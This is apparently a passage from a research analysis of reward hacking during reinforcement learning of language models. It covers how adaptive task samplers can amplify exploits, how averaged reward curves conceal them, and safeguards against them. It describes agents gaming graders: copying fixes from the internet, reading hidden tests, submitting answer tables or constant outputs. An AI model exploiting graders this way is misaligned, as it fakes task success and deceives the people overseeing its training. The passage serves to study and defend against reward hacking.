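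Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested the effect of problem difficulty. They trained Qwen3-4B on what appears to be the same fake-test exploit that Deng and colleagues studied, with ten 400-step runs per setting. Each training set had 992 LeetCode problems. The model's success rate before training was 20% on the hard set, 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set.

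Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended up hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. A run counted as hacking once its exploits outnumbered its correct answers. Takeover came an average of 70 steps later on the easy set. The difference in how many runs hacked is modest on its own (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.09), but the delay was highly significant and the runs with monitors showed the same pattern.

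Wong and colleagues then extended the easy runs to 800 steps, but neither the hacking rate nor performance changed much. It looks as if some runs had learned to solve the problems honestly, which left little extra reward to gain from the exploit. If the easy problems had only slowed the exploit down, more runs should have adopted it in the second half.

They also tried rewarding each test passed, instead of giving a reward only when all of them passed. The exploit took over slightly later, but the difference was not significant. The first exploit appeared about as early as before, so the delay came after it. The first 50 exploits received smaller advantages, probably because partly correct programs raised the average reward in their groups.

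### Is medium difficulty the safest?

The strongest argument for adaptive sampling is that level replay and prompt filters favour half-solved tasks, where an exploit has to compete with many honest successes. Equal sampling also includes impossible tasks, where an exploit has no honest successes to compete with. An adaptive sampler could therefore delay an exploit, and might prevent it from taking over.

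Prime Intellect found this kind of pattern when it changed how it scored the writing rules but kept the hidden reward for "silver" the same.

| How the model earned the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Follow the easiest rule | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Follow any one rule | 1 from the start | 51 |
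| Average over all the rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the model could not improve on the visible task, either because it always failed or because it already got full marks. Banning the letter v had the same effect. Although the ban prohibited "silver", it made the visible reward so hard to raise that the model used the word more.

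The middle rows are so close that variation between single runs could explain their differences. The result for very easy tasks also conflicts with the growth model, in which an exploit grows most slowly when p is near 1, because the rewards differ. In the coding tasks, an exploit earns nothing extra on a problem the model already solves. Prime Intellect's hidden reward was added to the visible one and remained available however well the model followed the rules.

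If every response in a group has the same visible reward, GRPO gives a bonus of this kind full-sized advantages even if it is worth only 0.01, because the bonus is the only source of variance and GRPO divides by the standard deviation. By contrast, if the visible reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the bonus is worth 0.1, then at h = 0.01 the exploit grows at about a twentieth of the speed it would with a constant visible reward.

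Very easy tasks are therefore safe from an exploit that replaces honest work, but not from one that earns extra reward on top of it, such as flattering a judge. Tasks of medium difficulty have some protection against both kinds of exploit, and very hard tasks have none.

Hard tasks may also start with a higher exploit rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five commercial and open models, without further training, on text games with built-in exploits and found that most models used the exploits more often as the games became harder.

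However, this protection lasts only while the exploit is rare. Once the exploit begins to succeed on impossible tasks, their measured success rates make them look moderately difficult. The sampler then draws more of these tasks, where no honest solution competes with the exploit.

### Why an easy-first order can still speed up hacking

Deng and colleagues found that training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. This seems to contradict the result of Wong and colleagues, but their easy set left out the hardest problems, while the easy-first order moved those problems to the end of the run, where the model trained on them together. Deng and colleagues suggest that onset came earlier because the batch then contained few honest solutions to compete with the exploit.

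The label "easy" is also relative. A set with a 49% success rate is medium difficulty by most samplers' standards, so neither experiment shows what happens when a run trains mainly on problems the model nearly always solves.

Easy-first schedules are popular because hard tasks alone may give the model no reward to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on block-stacking puzzles. The model solved none of the hard puzzles when it trained only on those, 21% when it trained on a mix of four levels, and 33% with a schedule that moved quickly from easy levels to harder ones. They warn that too much time on trivial tasks teaches the model shortcuts that fail later, which they also call reward hacking. But they measured accuracy and did not plant an exploit, so we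 can't tell from their results whether the schedule would make one take over sooner.

Reordering problems can substantially delay the onset of hacking, even without removing any problems or fixing the grader. Deng and colleagues used a simulator of hacking dynamics to choose four orders for the same problems, then tested them in real runs. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders: random, easiest first, most hackable first, and least hackable first. The model's rate of honest solutions before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

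An adaptive sampler also changes the order of tasks, so in principle it could move onset by a similar amount in either direction. But the simulator used information that adaptive samplers lack. It started from up to 1,024 rollouts per problem, each labelled as correct, hacking or other. A sampler that receives only the measured reward can't distinguish correct rollouts from hacking ones.

### More rollouts per step

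Deng and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of extra samples. They raised the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 and 64, and found that more rollouts per prompt can make onset earlier. With 16 prompts per step, this also raised the total from 256 rollouts per step to as many as 1,024.

The growth model predicts such a result. At h = 0.01, an average group of 64 pushes L 1.8 times as far as an average group of 16, but it uses four times as many rollouts, so the push per rollout falls by more than half. The exploit could therefore take over in fewer steps but after more rollouts.

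A sampler that raises an environment's weight instead adds groups of the same size, and because the budget is fixed, other environments receive fewer. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that more attempts can speed up an exploit, but it doesn't measure the effect of moving attempts from one environment to another.

More groups would also give the honest solutions more practice. If the exploit and the honest skill both grow in proportion to w, tripling w makes both grow three times as fast and doesn't change which one prevails. By this reasoning, an environment sampler mostly affects when an exploit takes over, while a task sampler can affect whether it does, because it changes how much the exploit has to compete with honest solutions.

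### Spread between prompts

So far the exploit rate has been the same on every task, but an exploit learned on one prompt may not carry over to others. Extra sampling of a few tasks can speed up hacking across an environment only if the exploit carries over.

The simulator of Deng and colleagues estimates this effect. For every prompt it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else, and updates them after each batch:

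new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

Both α and β depend on the outcomes in the whole batch. The α term strengthens or weakens what the model already does on a prompt, and the β term adds behaviour learned from other prompts. When fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, these terms predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3% across eight settings. One setting had an error of 0, probably because its low learning rate kept every run from reaching onset. Excluding that setting, the average error is 12.9%.

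They then ranked prompts by how strongly a hack on one raised hacking on the others. The top prompt asked for the number of ways to colour a grid, and the sample solution listed the answers for the three sizes in the examples and returned 0 for any other size. Solutions like this were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the visible examples, but they came to dominate training. If a task sampler favoured such a prompt, hacking could spread well beyond that task.

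However, the β term is fitted, and every prompt in these runs had the same flaw. The term shows that hacking on different prompts tends to rise together in a way the simulator can predict, but it can't show how far an exploit would spread from a flawed environment to a sound one.

Models seem to differ in how readily they generalize hacking from one problem to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a dataset of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack under RL unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits, and the researchers suspect that Qwen 3 tends not to generalize hacking across coding problems. In fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily. Khalifa and colleagues, however, found that hacking learned on their arithmetic task transferred to HumanEval, a standard set of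 programming problems.

Spread can also work against a confined exploit. In an environment where the exploit earns nothing, each attempt wastes a rollout that might have succeeded honestly, and GRPO discourages it. Suppose the model used the exploit equally often in every environment, and that one environment rewards it while N others have an honest success rate of one half. In the large-group model, the exploit rate then settles where

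h/(1 + h) = (w/N)²

With five other environments and w = 1, the exploit settles at about 4%. If a sampler triples the exploited environment's weight relative to the others, the exploit settles at 56%. Here the extra samples determine whether the exploit takes over, a much stronger effect than an 18% gain in speed. With 146 other environments, the exploit stays below 0.1% with either weight.

I suspect the equal-rate assumption fails in most large runs. A coding prompt that mentions `run_tests()` looks very different from a geometry problem, so a capable model can learn to cheat on one and not the other. Training on the other environments then does little to slow the exploit, and the separate growth model fits better. The stronger effect is most plausible in a run with a few similar environments, only one of which has the flaw.

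### The missing comparison

I found no experiment that trains a model under both adaptive and uniform sampling with an exploit confined to a few tasks. Deng and colleagues fixed their orders in advance, and neither Wong and colleagues nor Prime Intellect used an adaptive sampler.

Such an experiment would need many runs to detect a late sampling effect. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%. Noise of that size could easily hide an 18% change. A sampler that responds to the first success should be easier to test, because the predicted change is much larger.

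The comparison would also have to count both steps and rollouts, since dynamic sampling uses more rollouts per update. It would need a third group of runs with the adaptive sampler but a repaired grader. Without that group, the exploit might take over sooner only because the sampler speeds up everything the model learns.

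## What average reward shows and hides

The remaining premise is that the averages engineers watch do not reveal an exploit. The usual chart plots the average reward over all rollouts in a step. In a run with many environments, that average is

R = Σ w(i) · r(i)

Here w(i) is environment i's share of the rollouts and r(i) is its mean measured reward. R changes when rewards change within environments, and also when rollouts move between environments with different average rewards. The two effects add up exactly:

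change in R = Σ old w(i) · change in r(i) + Σ change in w(i) · new r(i)

The first sum is what R would have gained with fixed weights. The second is the effect of moving rollouts between environments, and it can be large even when the model has learned nothing. For example, moving 10% of all rollouts from an environment with an average reward of 0.2 to one with an average of 0.8 raises R by 0.06.

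### One exploited environment among 147

Suppose 146 environments average 0.5 throughout, and an exploit raises reward in the one remaining environment from 0.05 to 0.95. Under equal sampling, R rises from 0.497 to 0.503, a gain of about 0.006. If the sampler also triples that environment's share of rollouts to 2%, roughly what the learning-progress rule did by the end of a 20-step climb, R rises by about 0.012. About half of that gain comes from higher reward within the environment and the rest from the extra rollouts there.

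This even split depends on the formula. Another common formula averages the old and new values of both weights and rewards. Under that formula, the whole 0.012 would count as a change in reward within environments, because the exploited environment's old and new rewards average 0.5, the same as in every other environment. A dashboard that separates "learning" from "reweighting" should state which formula it uses.

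Both gains are small compared with the noise in average reward. If success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each group has 16 rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1, the mean reward of a group has a standard deviation of about 0.31. Averaging over 200 groups reduces this to about 0.022. The average rewards of two neighbouring steps therefore typically differ by about 0.03 through chance differences in which tasks are sampled and how the rollouts go.

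| Exploited environment's final share | Rise in average reward | Rise relative to the noise in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (equal sampling) | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.048 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.228 | 10.5 |

Averaging over many steps makes a small rise easier to detect. To detect the 0.012 rise at two standard errors, an engineer would need about 25 steps before the exploit and 25 after it. The 0.006 rise would need about 100 on each side, or an entire 200-step run. Larger batches also reduce the noise. Zarov and colleagues raised theirs from 200 groups to as many as 900, and at 900 the noise in one step falls to about 0.010.

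Oversampling increases the exploit's effect on this average, so the premise that averages hide the exploit needs correcting. At a 2% share, though, the rise is still smaller than the noise in one step.

Early in the exploit's growth, however, the average reward R can fall. Extra rollouts in an environment raise R only if its new reward is above the average across the other environments. Suppose an exploit raises the reward in an impossible environment from 0 to 0.3 while the sampler triples that environment's share of rollouts. The higher reward adds 0.0020 to R, but the extra weight on a below-average environment subtracts 0.0027, so R falls slightly while the exploit spreads.

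### Why the rise passes for progress

A small rise in average reward also looks like ordinary learning. In Zarov and colleagues' run, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 steps. If training reward rose at the same rate, it would gain 0.012 in about 45 steps.

Other changes during that run could move the average by as much without any learning. The rollout time limit kept growing, and a task's reward was whatever the agents had accumulated when time ran out. In an environment that rewards partial progress, a longer limit can raise an unchanged model's reward. Many of the open-source environments were also added partway through. Adding ten environments that average 0.2 to 137 that average 0.5, for example, would lower the equally weighted mean by 0.02, which more than cancels the exploit's effect.

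Different reward scales make the average even harder to interpret. Zarov and colleagues note that the averages in their own training chart combine environments with different scales. If rewards in one environment go up to 100, an ordinary move from 40 to 41 adds 0.007 to the equally weighted average. That is more than an exploit adds by completely taking over an environment where rewards range from 0 to 1. But an exploit that raises the reward in the 100-point environment from 5 to 95 would add 0.6, which would be obvious.

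Penalties can have the same effect as a large scale. Zarov and colleagues subtract 0.1 per token for a turn containing a malformed tool call. If the penalty is summed over the tokens, as their reward formula suggests, a malformed turn of 50 tokens loses 5 points. Reducing such turns from 10 to 8 per 1,000 rollouts would then raise average reward by 0.01. This real but ordinary improvement would look about the same size on the chart as the exploit.

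### What happens when the log leaves out filtered groups

So far the average has included every rollout, but with dynamic sampling, the software may compute it from only the groups that pass the filter. With 16 rollouts per group and rewards of 0 or 1, each of these groups has between 1 and 15 successes, so its mean lies between 0.06 and 0.94. This average excludes groups in which all 16 rollouts used the exploit.

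For the table, we assume that a fifth of the groups in each of the other 146 environments are mixed and average 0.5. We also assume that all environments have equal weight and that every task in the exploited environment has the same success rate.

| Measured success rate in the exploited environment | Its groups that survive | Average over all groups | Average over surviving groups |
|---|---|---|---|
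| 0.05 | 56% | 0.497 | 0.492 |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 56% | 0.503 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.503 | 0.500 |

Up to a success rate of 0.95, the filter enlarges the exploit's effect on the filtered average, because the exploited environment supplies more than its usual share of the surviving groups. The effect disappears once every attempt in that environment succeeds. If the environment was impossible at the start, the filtered average begins and ends at 0.500, although the measured reward in that environment rose from 0 to 1.

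This average hides legitimate progress in the same way. *DAPO* reports a growing number of all-correct prompts, and filtering would remove those from the average too. A curve that stays near the middle is therefore normal in a healthy run and is very weak evidence for or against an exploit.

#### Two training libraries

Whether engineers see the filtered average depends on whether the code computes it before or after filtering. *Recipe* (2025) documents dynamic sampling in verl, a widely used open-source library for RL on language models. In its example configuration, the trainer draws 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512, so at most a third of the prompts reach the update.

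In a copy of verl's *DAPO* trainer that a programmer annotated and posted in October 2025, the trainer computes reward statistics only after filtering, from the batch that remains. Trinity-RFT's *trinity.trainer.verl.utils module* documents a function adapted from the one verl uses for this. It returns the mean, maximum and minimum of the scores and rewards in the batch it receives. The ordinary training-reward curve in that version of verl therefore covers only the groups that remained after filtering. If engineers turn on the option to save rollouts, the saved rollouts also come from the filtered batch.

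An average over the training batch can leave out most of the rollouts. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports that dynamic sampling generated up to three to nine times more samples than each batch used. Some of the extra samples came from useful groups that did not fit in the batch. At nine times the batch size, the batch average covers about 11% of the rollouts.

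NVIDIA's library, NeMo RL, logs the reward for surviving groups separately as `filtered_reward`, so its ordinary reward curve probably covers all prompts, although NVIDIA's guide to dynamic sampling does not define that curve. The guide also lists counts of the generation rounds a batch needed and the useful samples left over once it was full. An engineer can use these two counts to work out the share of groups that survived.

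If the ordinary curve does cover all prompts, the two averages together reveal something that neither reveals alone. With rewards of 0 or 1,

share of all-correct groups = average over all groups − (share surviving × average over survivors)

Suppose the overall average reward is 0.55, and 40% of groups survive filtering with an average reward of 0.5. Then 35% of groups are all correct, since 0.55 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35. This percentage would climb from 0 towards 100% in the exploited environment but change by at most 0.7 percentage points across the whole run, so the calculation is useful mainly for separate environments.

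Other summary statistics add only limited information. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.experience.metric_utils* (2026) includes a function that returns a metric's mean, maximum, minimum, median, standard deviation and histogram. For rewards of 0 or 1, the histogram has two bars and contains the same information as the mean. The maximum could help reveal an exploit that gets a higher reward than any honest solution, unless another environment in the same chart gives even higher rewards.

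#### Counting the filtered groups

Some libraries also log how many groups have no variance. Ai2's documentation for its Open Instruct trainer, *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, lists the share of samples that still carry a gradient alongside the mean score. *Training Metrics* (2026), from the documentation for verl-omni, a related library that trains image generators, lists the share of zero-variance groups. According to that documentation, a share that stays above about 0.5 is a sign of saturated rewards or badly matched difficulty.

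Both metrics count all-correct and all-wrong groups together, because both have zero reward variance. An impossible environment produces only all-wrong groups before the exploit, mostly mixed groups while the exploit spreads, and only all-correct groups at the end, so the count returns to where it started. Separate counts of all-correct and all-wrong groups would show the change.

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes a case where such a count was very informative. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with verl's dynamic sampling. The reward combined correctness with another term, so wrong answers could earn different amounts. Two runs differed only in whether the filter checked for variation in the total score or in correctness.

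| Filter looks for variation in | Validation accuracy, start to step 40 | Mean response length, start to end | Steps that needed a second round of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.716 to 0.160 | 266 to 14 tokens | 0 of 40 |
| Correctness | 0.714 to 0.763 | 271 to 310 tokens | 29 of 40 |

With the total score, nearly every all-wrong group had some variation in reward and passed the filter. The batches filled immediately, and the model learned from differences between wrong answers. The number of refills differed clearly between the two runs, and an engineer could check it during training, before the next validation.

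An exploit confined to a few tasks would change the refill count much less. If a fifth of the groups elsewhere survive and one environment in 147 goes from having no surviving groups to having all of them survive, a run needs about 974 groups to collect 200 survivors instead of 1,007. This 3% drop may not show up in verl, which counts only whole rounds of generation. The refill count is good at catching faults that affect most prompts, but validation accuracy catches those too.

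### Three ways to average

An engineer could also give every environment equal weight in the average, however often the sampler draws it. This removes the effect of moving rollouts between environments, so any remaining change comes from rewards within them. Or the engineer could test the model on a fixed set of held-out tasks, which the sampler cannot influence directly.

The table compares these averages for the earlier example, assuming that 5% of honest attempts in the exploited environment succeed. At onset, half of the rollouts in that environment use the exploit. At saturation, the measured reward is 0.95 and the environment's share is 2%. The held-out set contains the same environments in equal proportions, and the exploit also works on its tasks.

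| Average | Change at onset | Change at saturation |
|---|---|---|
| All training rollouts, as sampled | +0.003 | +0.012 |
| Training environments, equally weighted | +0.003 | +0.006 |
| Held-out tasks, same flawed grader | +0.003 | +0.006 |
| Held-out tasks, sound grader | −0.0002 | −0.0003 |

The three averages based on the flawed grader are nearly identical when the exploit begins, which is when a warning would be most useful. At that point, the exploited environment's reward is close to the average elsewhere, so giving it more rollouts has little effect on the averages.

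Held-out tasks do little to reveal an exploit if they use the same grader as the training tasks. The annotated copy of verl's trainer loads the training and validation graders from the same settings, so unless engineers configure them separately, both would have the same flaw. The validation score would then rise with the training reward, making the improvement look real.

Testing on a fixed set of tasks makes the average reward much less noisy, because task difficulty no longer varies between tests. With ten tasks per environment and 16 rollouts per task, the noise in the average would be about 0.003 instead of 0.022. That is nearly low enough to detect the 0.006 rise, though each test would take 23,520 rollouts. The noise would still be far too high to detect the drop of 0.0003 under a sound grader. That drop is tiny because the model could rarely solve these tasks without the exploit,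 so its reward on them had little room to fall.

The averages over real benchmarks also hide a lot. Scores improved on 12 of the 16 held-out benchmarks that Zarov and colleagues used, and just three of them supplied about 55% of the total gain. The other four did not improve, which the average of 51.8% gives no hint of. (This is a point about averages. A flat benchmark score is not evidence of an exploit.)

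Separate curves avoid most of these problems. In the example, the exploited environment gets between one and four groups per step, so its curve is very noisy, but a jump of 0.9 is still more than three times the noise. Extra sampling also makes this curve smoother. Not every library offers such curves by default. In Trinity-RFT's *Monitor Metrics Reference*, only evaluation metrics include the task set's name, so the standard training metrics do not distinguish between task sets.

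### The sampler's own log

Engineers also need to know which of the 147 curves to look at, and the weights an adaptive sampler already computes could help. Under the learning-progress rule, if an environment's reward was steady before a 20-step climb, the first ten steps of the climb raise its weight by a factor of about 2.4. The average reward has moved by only about 0.003 by then. The rule also divides each change by the environment's own variability, so weights are comparable between environments with different reward scales.

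Noise weakens this signal. If chance moves each weight by about 10%, the highest of 147 environments' weights will usually be about 30% above normal. When readings are noisy, the same climb raises the exploited environment's weight no further than that. Its reward curve, averaged over several steps, is then a better way to detect the exploit than its sampling weight.

The weight can also rise because the model is forgetting a skill. Logging the trend with its sign, before the sampler takes the absolute value, would distinguish the two cases. And since all the weights add up to 1, an environment's weight can rise just because progress has slowed elsewhere. Comparing the environment's trend with its own past values avoids this problem.

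Prompt filters have no environment weights to log, but the share of surviving groups in each environment can serve a similar purpose. This share rises and then falls as an exploit spreads through impossible tasks. Level replay ranks the tasks within an environment, and a task that suddenly moves to the top after many failures may be worth inspecting.

An engineer can't tell an exploit from a legitimate breakthrough using these logs alone, so a sudden rise in an environment's weight only suggests which rollouts to read first. Suppose 30 environments show such a rise during a 200-step run, and somebody reads 20 rollouts from each. They would read 600 of at least 640,000 rollouts, or about 0.1%. That is manageable if each rollout is a short program, but a great deal of work if each contains several hours of messages between up to nine agents.

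## Exploits found in a training run that used all three kinds of sampling

In one document, Zarov and colleagues published both the formulas for their samplers and a detailed record of the exploits they found. Their 147-environment run combined all three kinds of sampling, so it is a good case for checking the argument against real exploits.

During the run, the team merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories. Many of these fixes were unrelated to exploits and dealt with crashed sessions, graders that marked correct work as wrong, and agents that collided on shared files.

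### How the team looked for exploits

The team ran an audit every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from the training logs. It made four kinds of check:

1. Events that should be impossible, such as a session with two final grades.
2. The share of sessions lost to technical failures.
3. Signs of known tricks in the agents' tool calls and their results, such as attempts to read the grader's files.
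4. Suspicious scores. The team looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, and it rebuilt and inspected the work behind the three best sessions in each environment.

It then confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

With 147 environments, the last check means inspecting at most 441 top sessions per round. It works well where scores vary, because an exploit there tends to stand out as a record or a cluster. In a pass-or-fail environment, honest and exploiting sessions all earn the same top score, so reviewers must rely mostly on the search for known tricks. Zarov and colleagues report that many kinds of fault first appeared in rollouts, not in code review.

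### Six classes of exploit

| Class | Environments with a fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages contain reference material | 60 | After a failed submission, SWE-rebench V2 listed every hidden test by name |
| The agent can find the solution in the environment or online | 14 | In 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the finished code was still in the repository |
| The agent hands the work to an existing program | 15 | A server meant to be written in Rust started a Python server instead |
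| The submission contains a table of answers | 2 | A compiler scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest one |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | Graphics drivers that rejected every shader scored 0.71 to 0.76, against 0.37 for the best honest one |
| The reward itself favours the wrong behaviour | 11 | Passive or losing play earned as much as active or winning play |

The classes overlap, and the counts are numbers of flawed environments. In all but a few cases, Zarov and colleagues don't say how often the model exploited a flaw.

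At least 60 of the 147 environments had a flaw, so a single exploited environment is the simplest case but probably not the typical one. Suppose reward climbed in 60 environments over the same 20 steps and stayed flat in the other 87. Each of the 60 would get about 1.1% of the samples, less than the 1.9% a lone exploited environment would get, because the extra weight would be split among them. Their combined share would still rise from 41% to 66%. If each gained 0.9 in reward, the equally weighted average would rise by about 0.37, which would be easy to notice. The team kept closing flaws during the run, so 60 simultaneous climbs are unlikely, but a handful at a time is plausible.

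### What the samplers would have received in two cases

Two of the audit findings include enough numbers to estimate how the samplers responded. The estimates below are inferred from those numbers and the published formulas, because Zarov and colleagues report no sampler scores for either environment. The estimates are based on the assumptions that each session was one rollout and that the exploit was equally common on every task.

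The first case comes from OpenSWE, an environment in which agents repair software. In one audit, agents had retrieved the existing fix or its repository from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest. If each session earned either 0 or 1, 14 of those 24 sessions succeeded and 2 of the other 42 did, so the exploit would account for 14 of the 16 successes.

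| Quantity | At the success rate of the other sessions | At the success rate of all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5% | 24% |
| Learnability | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Expected task score from one group of 16 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Groups that survive the filter | 56% | 99% |

The task score is calculated assuming normalised advantages and has a maximum of 1. At these rates, a session that retrieved the fix would get an average advantage of about +0.8 and any other session about −0.45, so each update would push the model towards retrieving fixes.

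With the exploit, the filter would let through about 1.8 times as many groups from this environment. If the environment had more than about 270 tasks, the higher task score might have had no effect, because at an equal share of the starting batch size the run might never have repeated a task.

The comparison may exaggerate the exploit's effect. Sixty-six sessions make up only about four groups of 16, and the sessions that retrieved a fix may have had easier tasks, so some might have succeeded without it.

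In the second case, the task was to write a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that runs other programs stored in a compact binary format. Of 225 sessions, 53 (24%) ended at exactly 28.74 points, the score for reporting an error on every input. This was 75% of the best honest score, which must therefore have been about 38.

If all the other sessions had scored 0, the task score would have been about 0.8, nearly the same as in OpenSWE. But honest attempts at a task with partial credit usually earn a range of scores, which gives a task score of about 0.87 if they are spread evenly and about 0.8 if they follow a bell curve. Level replay would therefore have treated the task much the same with or without the exploit, and the filter would have kept nearly all of the task's groups either way. The exploit would have changed how both treated the task only near saturation, when most rollouts in a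 group earned the same 28.74 points.

This exploit could also have disappeared without a fix. The constant answer has a positive advantage only while the group average is below 28.74, so training would start to discourage it if honest attempts came to average more than that. The exploits in the compiler and graphics environments scored higher than every honest attempt, so honest attempts would have had to improve a great deal before they could displace the exploits.

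The environment sampler would probably have responded weakly in both cases. The exploit raised the average reward by about 0.19 in OpenSWE and by at most 6.8 points in the interpreter environment. The average of a single group varies by chance by about half as much (0.11 and 3.1), and each environment got only one or two groups per step at the starting batch size. Of the three methods, the prompt filter would probably have amplified the OpenSWE exploit most, although it is the simplest and stores no history.

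### When a fix moves the exploit elsewhere

The OpenSWE audit took place after the team had removed the solutions from the repositories' version history. Agents could still find them online, and did so in more than a third of the sessions. In SWE-rebench V2, another software-repair environment, 11 of the 19 sessions that received full reward had downloaded material from the network.

In a similar case, the compiler environment already graded each submission on altered copies of the test programs to catch submissions that used a table of answers, but one agent's table still matched all 518 altered programs. Deeper changes to the test programs raised the table's failure rate to 98.6%. Zarov and colleagues consider generating new test programs for each build the complete fix.

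Each such move makes the reward change again, and a learning-progress sampler responds to that change. In the earlier example, with a 20-step climb and a repair 30 steps later, the environment's relative weight ended at 1.5. If a second exploit starts ten steps after the repair and also takes 20 steps to climb, the weight returns to about 2.2. The environment would get extra samples for most of those 80 steps without any real improvement. Noise would shrink the effect, as it does for a single climb.

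Level replay and the prompt filter respond faster. If every rollout fails after the fix, the filter drops the task's groups, and its score falls within a few visits. The first success by the new route brings a mixed group back into training and restores most of the score.

A second exploit may also spread faster than the first. By then training has rewarded the model for finding existing solutions, and if that habit carries over to other sources, the new exploit starts from a higher rate. The high rate in OpenSWE fits this explanation, but the audit figures do not show when agents began to use the network.

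### Linking the exploits to the sampling weights

Zarov and colleagues plot how often the run sampled its environments over time, but they do not relate the changes to exploits or fixes. We therefore cannot tell from their account whether the run trained more on exploited environments.

To find out, researchers would need each environment's sampling weight and average reward at every step, the share of rollouts that used each exploit, and the step when each fix took effect. They would also need the task scores for level replay and the number of groups the filter dropped.

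Researchers could use these logs to test the premise about sampling weights without training another model. They could replace each exploiting rollout's reward with the one a sound grader would have given, then recompute the sampling weights with the same formulas. The difference between the recomputed and actual weights would measure how far the exploits shifted sampling at each step.

A simple correlation between exploits and weights would be less reliable. Auditors see more sessions from an environment that the run samples more often, so they are more likely to find its exploits even if those exploits didn't raise its weight. Technical faults can also affect the weights, for example when false zeros lower an environment's average reward.

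To test whether extra samples speed up an exploit, researchers would still have to train with both adaptive and fixed weights. Repeating the 147-environment run would be expensive, but a few environments and a small model would probably be enough to test the mechanism.

### Other training reports

Other training reports describe some of the same problems. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes coding agents that obtained the reference source code directly during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which covers a family of models from Xiaomi, documents this behaviour in more detail. Its agents installed newer versions of a package or looked up the original bug discussion to copy the fix.

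Before training, Xiaomi had a separate agent attack each environment, fixed the exploits it found, and repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit. During training, a second agent compared the rollouts in each mixed group for most coding tasks. It set the reward of any confirmed hack to 0 before the system computed advantages. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout. Applied to the OpenSWE sessions, this correction would lower the success rate from 24% to 3%, and a sampler that used the corrected rewards would be unlikely to favour those tasks.

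The 2% figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, the online check covers only mixed groups, so it would miss a group in which every rollout copied the answer, although Xiaomi also audited rollouts offline. Second, Zarov and colleagues found the finished code in about a fifth of the MiMo coding tasks they used, even though Xiaomi says it removed later versions of the code from its repositories. The released tasks may differ from the ones Xiaomi trained on, but this suggests such cleaning is easy to get wrong.

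The result is also weak evidence about adaptive sampling, because *MiMo-V2.6* reports its task mix as fixed percentages, with 68% for coding, and mentions no adaptive rule in its training setup. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to covering both adaptive sampling and reward exploits. In that run, which generated over 100 million rollouts, the team chose tasks to avoid groups in which every rollout got zero reward or every rollout got full reward, and a judge gave confirmed hacks no reward.

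*Maco-RL* (2026) describes a sampler that could keep returning to an exploited task. It draws one family of tasks uniformly and uses three pools for the others. Tasks that the model has never solved get 20% of the samples, tasks that it has solved at least once get 60%, and tasks from earlier stages of training get the rest. A first success moves a task permanently from the first pool to the second, where its weight depends on its success rate p in the latest group of eight:

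weight = e^(−(p − 0.25)²/0.125)

The weight peaks at two successes out of eight, very close to the 24% success rate in OpenSWE. If a task enters the second pool through one exploit and then fails every time, its weight is still 61% of the maximum. The weight falls to about 1% when all eight rollouts succeed. Whether moving to the second pool makes a task more likely to be sampled depends on how many tasks are in each pool.

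Filtering before training can also favour exploits. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes removing mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in more than 50% or less than 12.5% of eight attempts. The lower limit removes every problem with no successes. Of any problems with no honest solution, the filter therefore keeps exactly those where one to four of the attempts fooled the grader.

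Filtering during training can have a stronger effect as the model improves. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which used groups of eight, reports that the share of zero-variance groups rose from 44.7% to 51.4% with one of two agent frameworks, because all-solved groups increased faster than all-wrong groups decreased. If the run dropped those groups and refilled its batches, an exploited task that always gave mixed groups would supply about 1.8 times as many groups per update as it would without filtering at the start of training, and about 2.1 times as many by the end.

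## Safeguards: sampling rules, held-out checks and monitors

Fixing the grader is the best remedy for an exploit, but somebody has to find the flaw first. Until then, engineers can limit how strongly the sampler responds to a gain in reward, compare the gain with a second score, or run a monitor that flags suspicious rollouts.

### Limits on the sampler

Zarov and colleagues clip and normalise changes in reward, but they describe no cap on an environment's weight, no uniform share across environments and no reset after a repair. The table shows the effect of adding such safeguards to their environment sampler one at a time. It uses the earlier assumptions, with no noise and no change in the other 146 environments. The last column is for an environment where one rollout in 16 succeeds after a long run of failures.

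| Rule | Share after a 20-step exploit climb | Share after a 100-step honest climb | Share after a first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.9% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Cap at twice the equal share | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
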